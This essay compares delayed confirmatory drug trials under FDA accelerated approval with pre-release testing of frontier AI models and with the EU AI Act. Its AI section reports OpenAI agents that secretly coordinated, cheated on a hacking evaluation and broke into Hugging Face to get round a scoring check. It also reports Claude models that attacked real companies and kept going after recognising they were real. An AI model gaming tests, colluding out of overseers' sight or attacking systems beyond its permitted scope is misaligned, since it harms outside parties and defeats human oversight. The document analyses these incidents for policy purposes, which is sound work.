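Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), counts 278 accelerated approvals of all kinds up to the end of 2021. The other rows below come from *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*; from Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*; and from a 2024 JAMA paper, whose results appear in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). The studies of cancer drugs count each approved use separately and cover some of the same approvals.

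| Accelerated approvals | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2021 (278) | about 50% | 13% | 37% |
| Cancer, 1992–2022 (166) | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 (90) | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 (46) | 63% | 22% | 15% |

The conversion rates include drugs that had not been shown to help patients live longer or have a better quality of life. In the JAMA paper, Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital looked for evidence of either benefit after more than five years of follow-up. They found it for 20 of the 46 approvals (43%). The FDA had converted 29, so at least nine drug uses got full approval without such evidence.

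Seven of the 46 still had studies in progress. Excluding them, the share with a proven benefit rises to about half, which is a fairer measure of how the early approvals turned out.

The three researchers also examined all 48 conversions among cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023. The FDA relied on longer survival in 40% of them and on progression-free survival in 44%. In most of the rest, it relied on the response rate, sometimes with the response's duration, so a second surrogate result confirmed the first. It converted one approval even though the confirmatory study had failed.

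Requiring proof that a drug extends survival isn't always reasonable. Patients with a slow-growing cancer may take several other treatments after the trial, which can hide the drug's effect on how long they live, and delaying the cancer's growth may be valuable in itself. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff recommends good data on quality of life for such cancers and an emphasis on survival for the deadliest ones. This seems sensible, but it doesn't support the case for the drugs in the study that had no evidence of improving either survival or quality of life.

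Naci and colleagues combined trial results with insurance data to estimate the value of early access to cancer treatments. They looked at 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who got one of 90 treatments during its period of early approval. They estimated that these people gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or around five months each on average. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained.

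Few patients gained close to the average. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the extra years. About 31,000 people who took breast cancer drugs gained a total of 1,648 years, or under three weeks each, at a cost of $4.5 million per year gained. About 17% of all the patients took a drug for a use that the company or the FDA later withdrew, and by 2020 the share was 26%.

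These estimates rest on rough assumptions. The model counts no gain where there were no survival data, which may be too harsh, and where it was unclear which use of a drug a patient had, it counts the one that extended life. But the general pattern is believable, and it makes the programme hard to judge by its average. Abolishing accelerated approval in 2012 would have left the melanoma patients worse off, but keeping it meant that many other people spent months on drugs that did nothing for their survival.

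### Makena

Makena took 12 years to go from approval to withdrawal. It is a synthetic hormone injected into pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women published in 2003, it cut premature births by about a third, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. The agency treated fewer premature births as a sign that babies would be healthier, and required a second trial to check whether they were.

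That trial compared the drug with a placebo in about 1,700 women. According to the company's announcement on Pipeline Review, 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo. Among the babies, 5.4% in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group became seriously ill or died. Neither difference was statistically significant.

BioPharma Dive reports that the company finished the trial in 2019, 64 months late. Difficulty recruiting participants caused much of the delay. Doctors had begun prescribing the hormone after the 2003 trial, as EBSCO explains, so American women had little reason to join a study that might give them a placebo. More than three quarters of the participants came from other countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine.

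This let Makena's defenders argue that the drug might still work for American women at higher risk. In the first trial, about 31% of the women on the placebo had given birth before 35 weeks, almost three times the rate in the second. The argument wasn't absurd, but it would have been much weaker if the company had recruited enough higher-risk American women before the drug went on sale.

The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The company, by then Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which was held in October 2022. Covis wanted to keep selling the drug during further research, but FDA staff argued that only another placebo trial could settle the question and that nobody could run one while Makena was still approved. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023. Fortune (2023) called this the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with an early approval off the market.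 Avastin had lost one use but stayed on sale for others.

Getting the evidence took about eight of the 12 years, and acting on it took the other four. Researchers at Tufts Medical Center found that insurers' coverage of Makena stayed the same after the failed trial, according to Pink Sheet's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* (2022). The researchers suggested that the FDA's decision to leave the drug on the market may have encouraged insurers to do nothing.

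### Aducanumab

The evidence never came for aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen developed to clear clumps of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease and sold as Aduhelm. In 2019 the company stopped two large trials early because they seemed certain to fail. It then reanalysed the data and found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

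An FDA advisory committee voted against approving Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in November 2020. The FDA gave it accelerated approval the following June, because it judged that reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow patients' decline. Three advisers resigned. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory study.

The FDA used the surrogate differently here than it had for HIV. It had no long trials of indinavir yet, so it relied on blood tests instead. Biogen already had two long trials that measured memory and daily functioning, and the FDA turned to the surrogate after its advisers found those results unconvincing. People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues called this use of the programme a "salvage option" and thought it a sign that a drug would probably fail.

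In April 2022 Medicare said it would pay for Aduhelm and similar drugs only in approved studies. Few patients took Aduhelm, and in 2024 Biogen abandoned both the drug and the confirmatory study. Medicare's decision limited the harm and expense, but nobody will now find out whether the drug worked.

Amyloid clearance may have had some merit as a surrogate. Leqembi, another antibody that clears amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023. Its makers had already finished a large trial, so the FDA could convert this to full approval six months later. Patients on Leqembi declined 27% more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo, though the difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale and some doctors doubt that families would notice it.

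Aducanumab also led the inspector general to look for similar cases. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* covers a sample of 24 drugs and finds problems with three, which suggests that aducanumab's case was unusual but not unique. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its reviewers or advisers, and for two of them it had considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. Two are now off the market, and the third has a delayed confirmatory study.

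### Why the promised evidence arrives late

A company with an early approval is already selling its drug, and a confirmatory study can end those sales. Suppose the drug earns R a year, the study has a probability p of failing, and full approval would add B a year by, for instance, persuading more insurers to pay. Delaying the result by a year then brings in more than it costs whenever

pR > (1 − p)B.

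If the drug earns $500 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing, delaying the study by a year is worth an expected $200 million to the company. A prompt study would be more profitable only if full approval added more than $333 million a year. The company gains most from delay when it doubts its drug, which is also when patients most need the study's results.

The records are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. In the Medicare study, the average time between early approval and a final decision was 16 months for breast cancer drugs that extended life and 36 months for those that didn't. The comparison included only six approvals, and a drug that works well can also produce a clear result sooner.

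Most companies aren't late. When the inspector general checked in 2022, 104 approvals had unfinished studies, and 35 of those had missed an original deadline, four of them by between five and 12 years. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs whose studies were late. Senator Ron Wyden complained in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2022) that companies had taken advantage of the early-approval programme while the FDA "shied away" from using its authority. Some delays have innocent causes. Medical Economics mentions drugs that changed owners and treatments that improved so much during a study that its design no longer made sense.

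Selling the drug also makes the study harder to do. In Gans's model of AI adoption, wider use brings evidence sooner. With medicines, wider use can delay it, because a randomised trial needs people who will accept a chance of not getting the drug, and few will if their doctor can prescribe it. Some participants also leave a trial partway through to take the marketed drug. Ocaliva's maker said that patients on the placebo had done this, which would have made any benefit harder to detect.

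Companies can avoid the problem by studying different patients, such as people at an earlier stage of the same cancer who can't yet get the drug. That probably helps to explain why about 62% of the cancer conversions in the JAMA paper were for a different use from the original. Cliff warns that this can leave the first question unanswered. If the drug fails in the new group, doctors still don't know whether it helps the patients already taking it.

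A drug can stay on the market even after its confirmatory study clearly fails. Most companies withdraw a drug when the FDA asks them to, and only three have contested the request. Avastin's withdrawal for breast cancer took 11 months from the FDA's proposal, and Makena's took 30. Patients can also resist. In 2023 the FDA gave early approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The confirmatory study missed its main goal, but the agency gave the drug full approval for children who could still walk and extended early approval to those who couldn't. Several patients then died of liver failure, and in 2025 the FDA told the company, Sarepta, to stop shipping the drug. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency soon allowed it again for children who could walk.

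The parents' anger is understandable. Their children have a fatal disease and few alternatives, and an official who withdraws an approved drug seems to take away hope too. A regulator who refuses a drug at the start faces some of the same anger, but no family has yet come to rely on the treatment.

Sarepta has sold an earlier drug, Exondys 51, for ten years without producing the confirmatory data on time. Patients with Duchenne lack a muscle protein called dystrophin, and senior FDA staff thought a drug would have to restore it to about 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. In trials, Exondys 51 produced less than 1% of the normal level. The FDA approved it in 2016 over sharp internal disagreement. Late in 2025, Sarepta published results for two similar drugs, which after 96 weeks had made no significant difference to how well patients climbed stairs. It still plans to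 seek full approval for them.

### The 2022 reform and the results so far

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory study be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The same law created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and made companies report on their studies every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can withdraw an approval solely because the company doesn't pursue its study diligently.

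"Under way" could mean very little if a company only had to register a study. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says the agency will generally look for a realistic completion date, progress and plans that make that date believable, and enrolment of the first patients. If the FDA expects recruitment to collapse after approval, it may require full enrolment first. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for studies that depend on a future event such as an outbreak.

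This deals directly with recruitment, and it weakens the incentive to delay because the company has already spent much of the money. Drug companies and insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they mostly welcomed it. Clinical Leader (2026) cites data showing that studies that start before approval are more likely to finish on time. Differences between companies may explain part of that link, since a company with plenty of money and a promising drug will tend to start and finish early anyway. Lartruvo and Leqembi are still encouraging examples, Lartruvo of a quick failure and Leqembi of a quick success.

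The reform makes some patients wait longer for a drug that works. It would have done little harm in Leqembi's case, but a small company may be unable to pay for a large study until it has something to sell.

Withdrawals have become more common. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA's list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval grew by six between 1999 and 2021 and has grown by 25 since. The increase began when the FDA started to review approvals whose studies had failed, which was before the reform. The first contested case under the new procedure, over the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months. But Pepaxto's maker had less to gain from a long fight than Makena's owners did, because it had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

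The trend in speed is less clear. One analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite found that the average time to withdraw a cancer approval fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024, and that conversion got faster too. Some of this improvement may be an illusion, because a drug approved in 2020 could enter the second average only if its case had ended within about four years, and the slow cases are still unresolved. Liu, Cliff and Kesselheim also found faster withdrawals among approvals from 2013–2017, but conversions took 3.6 years, up from 1.6.

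Many confirmatory studies are still late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, from April 2026, reports that 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation (27%) had passed their deadlines. In China the figure was 4 of 78, though fewer deadlines may have come due there. A cancer drug typically takes about three years to move from early to full approval, so the first drugs approved under the new law are only now old enough to show whether it has helped.

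Confirmatory studies of two recently withdrawn drugs found harms that the early trials had been too small or too short to reveal. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) lists Andexxa, which doctors used to reverse the effect of blood thinners. In its follow-up trial, 14.6% of patients on Andexxa developed blood clots, against 6.9% of those who received the usual care. Andexxa left the market in December 2025, more than seven years after approval. Tazverik, a cancer drug approved in 2020, was withdrawn in June 2026 after patients in its confirmatory study developed new blood cancers at a higher rate. The delay in finding these harms damaged patients' health as well as costing them money.

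The FDA has kept a good deal of discretion. The inspector general asked it to define which applications must go to a new internal council on accelerated approval, a step that might have caught another case like aducanumab. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any change. The FDA can also choose whether to require that confirmatory studies be under way, because Congress wrote that it "may" do so.

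One early use of that discretion concerned Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles of boys and affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. In 2025 the FDA refused full approval to a drug called Forzinity and suggested that the company, Stealth BioTherapeutics, apply again using the strength of a knee muscle as a surrogate. It granted accelerated approval that September, before the confirmatory study had enrolled anyone. Stealth had planned to pay for the study by selling a voucher that comes with such approvals and gives its holder a faster FDA review of another drug. The exception is easy to defend, since without the approval there might have been no study, but the company now has to find volunteers among a very small number of patients who can get the drug without joining.

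## Tests of advanced AI for biological and cyber risks

Evidence about an AI model often arrives after the developer has replaced the model, whereas a confirmatory drug study, even if it is years late, still applies to the drug that patients are taking. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added safeguards against biological weapons before its tests were conclusive. A year later, several tests of hacking ability damaged outside companies while the developers were still trying to learn what their models could do.

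### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic explained at the time that a model must have the stronger safeguards if it reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" one. An unclear test result is therefore a reason to apply safeguards, whereas the rule that Newsom and Lofgren seemed to want for governments would treat it as a reason not to require them.

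The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the tests concentrated on biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers about ten kinds of test. In uplift trials, testers compared people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon, made with and without the model's help. Experts also tried to get dangerous help from the model directly. Other tests covered virology problems, knowledge of biological weapons, and ways around the screening of DNA orders. Most of the tests measured knowledge or planning more than laboratory skill. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help described in the threshold. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary safeguards at the same time, so the policy did not place every new model in the stricter category.

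Anthropic could act quickly because, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing the safeguards when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. A developer that waited for a clear sign of danger before starting would have to hold back its model until the safeguards were ready or release it without them.

The safeguards included software that checks requests and answers in real time and blocks a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the software, and added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a theft because the model is a very large file. The safeguards followed a marginal-risk standard, meaning that they targeted long chains of help that people could not already get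 without a language model and deliberately excluded single facts that anyone can look up.

The protections used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. Anthropic kept the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The decision fits the logic of option value, since a company can switch off a filter but cannot retrieve a stolen model or take back advice already given to a weapon-maker. It was also an easier decision than most governments face, because Anthropic could still sell the model at once. A precaution that delays a release is a far greater burden on the developer and its customers.

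### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Better evidence about the models of that period came almost nine months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do complex biology in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

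The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with was harmless. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The judges did not know who had used AI. The available models included Anthropic's Opus 4 series, with the safety filters off, so the trial came close to testing what Anthropic would have released if it had not acted in May.

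The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five people without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
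| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, by a pooled model | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The pooled model combines all five tasks and gives a more useful estimate, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded. They also split the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each step in all but one case. AI probably helped a little, mostly by getting people started.

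The participants' experience suggests why the models did not help more. The models could explain how to grow cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Many people in the AI group may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

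The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, was one of the study's two funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome measure before the work began, which left little room to skew the result.

### Why the null result settles little

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

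Whether a test found danger is therefore a separate matter from whether it could have. Let p be the probability, before the trial, that the effect is real, w the chance that the trial detects a real effect, and a the chance of a false alarm. After a trial that finds nothing, the probability of a real effect is

p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. With power w = 0.36 and a false-positive rate a = 0.05, a null result reduces the probability of a doubling from 50% to only 40%. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect would have reduced it to about 10%. A third group of novices, with an experienced biologist on call, would also have helped. If even they had rarely finished, the trial could hardly have shown that any adviser was useful.

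The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants got access to GPT-5 more than halfway through the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors with genetic sequences, one of the main weaknesses they saw, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. But some features of the trial make the danger look greater than it is. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

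The trial suggests that Anthropic's safeguards may have been unnecessary for the average beginner. But if Anthropic had waited for this evidence, it would have sold Opus 4 for almost nine months without the extra protection, only to get ambiguous results about a model it had already replaced. This is close to the case in the worked example on waiting where a government waits and learns nothing.

### Judgments about later models

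Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower, CB-1, covers help with making known weapons, and the higher, CB-2, covers novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would need.

Anthropic has treated its recent leading models as past the lower threshold, so the open question is whether they have crossed the higher one, CB-2. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if someone removed the safeguards. On 22 September it reached the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that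 Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the company's strongest model at the time, Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's test report, quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model for 16 hours on hard scientific problems. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

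One measure nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, while another stayed low, so the decision depended on how much weight Anthropic gave to each. Its judgment may well have been reasonable, and Mowshowitz agrees with the outcome. But he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. An if-then commitment is much less useful when nobody outside the company can tell which result would trigger it.

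Anthropic has continued to restrict access to its models as well as test them. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Some of the most relevant evidence has come from monitoring real users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. This does not prove that they intended to build a weapon or that Claude's help would have been decisive. But monitoring can reveal whether trained scientists use a model in this way, which no test before release could have shown.

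### The attack on Hugging Face

Tests for biological risk have so far been fairly safe to run. Tests of hacking ability are riskier because a model that can break into computers may break into ones outside the test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure its models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and relied on keeping them off the internet.

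Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

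Mistakes in the evaluation made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so those agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers, but they predicted that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, to get around this check, some of them mainly looking for clues about the scoring. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

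From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network. OpenAI connected that activity with Hugging Face on 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main revelations that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

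In this case, OpenAI already had some of the missing evidence, but its leaders did not see what it meant. According to its technical report, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, and one of the company's teams saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

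### Break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By 24 July it had found three incidents among about 141,000 test runs, and in August it found a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside contractor. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

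Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and entered a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and it continued after its written reasoning had recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the program within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get into a security company.
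- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.

Two of the companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were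 based only on what Claude wrote.

The September assessment also contains reassuring findings. Each incident involved a single model working on its assigned exercise, and none of the models tried to hide what they had done. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known security methods would prevent many such incidents. That is less reassuring in the case of OpenAI's agents, which reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them.

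### Harm before release

A rule that takes effect when a developer releases a model would have come too late for all of these incidents. In OpenAI's case it might never have applied, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype the company did not intend to release. One of Anthropic's four was also an internal research model. California's vehicle rules address a similar problem by requiring a permit before the first test on a public road, long before a company carries passengers.

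A model can be more dangerous before release than after. Developers remove the safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the version they test may be more likely to carry out an attack than the version they later sell. It may also run for many hours with nobody watching. Each of Anthropic's test runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and the company learned of the January incident seven months later.

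Government testers have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. A law that only required more evaluations could therefore lead to more accidents. The law would also need rules for how developers and governments conduct the tests, such as duties to check every connection before a run and monitor it throughout.

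The actual harm was modest, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis, and companies are now fixing their procedures. But the companies that were harmed had not agreed to be involved, and at least two of them did not know they had been.

### What the tests could have found

Anthropic had examined its models for dangerous behaviour before these incidents came to light. It wrote in September that this work "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and offered no permitted way to succeed. The chance that its earlier tests would have detected this particular fault was close to zero, so passing them was almost no evidence that the fault was absent. In the formula above, a null result does not change p when w is zero and false alarms are rare.

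Anthropic has since built such an exercise, a simulated version of the situation. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can tell from this how often they would attack a real system. Testers can't close this evaluation gap with the most realistic test, which is to let the models try on one, because that would repeat the original accident.

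Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists limitations of its assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

Careful tests take longer than models stay current. If an eight-week trial like the one in Boston had started on the day of Opus 5.5's test report, it would have ended on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2. After the Boston trial, Hong and colleagues needed another six months to publish. Automated tests are faster, but they mostly measure a model's knowledge, and the Boston trial showed that this is a poor predictor of what a beginner can do with the model. The MCNAIR review found that Anthropic's judgments about the higher threshold depend heavily on exercises with human experts, which are slow to organise. The newest automated test for that threshold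 that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

A regulator could use old results if the developer also showed how the new model differed, much as the miles Waymo drove before an update remain useful when the update is small. Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way about Opus 5.5. The method works while progress is gradual but fails if one model suddenly overcomes a weakness that limited all earlier models.

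Developers still assess most of this work themselves. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides what the results mean. It revised its threshold for novel weapons as recently as August. It has disclosed much that embarrassed it, and has given METR wide access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents. But even if its staff are honest, a company has an obvious interest in concluding that its most valuable product is safe enough to sell.

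Outside investigators have limits too. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training. Each of the roughly 1,300 records they received was extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed for the analysis. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it had kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

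## The EU AI Act and California's disclosure law

Outside investigators see only what an AI company agrees to show them, unless a law gives someone a right to more. The European Union and California both passed such laws without waiting for complete evidence about the risks. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems based on their use. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, lets frontier model developers choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices and report certain accidents. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems six days before the first were due to take effect. California's law took effect on time, but state officials decided that its reporting requirement did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

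### How the AI Act assigns duties

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, ChatGPT did not exist and most AI products did one job. The Act therefore sorts AI systems mainly by use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or if it is used for a purpose on a separate list. The list includes biometric identification, education, recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a minor supporting task, but not if it profiles people.

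A company that sells software for screening job applicants would have to assess the risks, train the software on suitable data, keep logs, and make sure a person can oversee the results. It would then have to check its own compliance, register the software in an EU database, and report serious incidents after the sale. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

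Lawmakers had good reason to worry about this use. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". But an official can't judge whether a particular product discriminates too much just from knowing that hiring software can discriminate. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number, and it sets no limit on how far error rates for men and women may differ.

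The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a company follows the relevant standards, the law presumes that it complies. A company can instead prove compliance in its own way, but it risks a regulator disagreeing.

### Why the standards ran late

The Commission gave two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, until 30 April 2025 to finish the standards. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed to skip some of their usual steps so that the main standards would be ready by the end of 2026. The first high-risk duties were due to begin months before then.

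Some of this delay was predictable. The Commission made its request in May 2023, before lawmakers had settled the text of the Act, and allowed less than two years for work that often takes three or more. Many of the experts who write European standards are volunteers, and national delegations have to agree on the result. The subject was also unusually hard. Engineers largely agree on how to test a lift cable, but not on how to test whether a hiring tool respects people's fundamental rights.

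In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included an if-then rule for the high-risk duties. They would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, or on fixed dates if that took too long. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and adopted the fixed dates.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
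|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice next year.

### Premature law or industry pressure

The delay can look like proof that the EU legislated too early. Lawmakers set a start date for duties that nobody could yet describe in detail, and a company that tried to comply in 2025 might have had to redo the work once the standards were published. Small companies without their own lawyers would have suffered most. Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 relied on guidance that did not exist also fits the AI Act fairly well.

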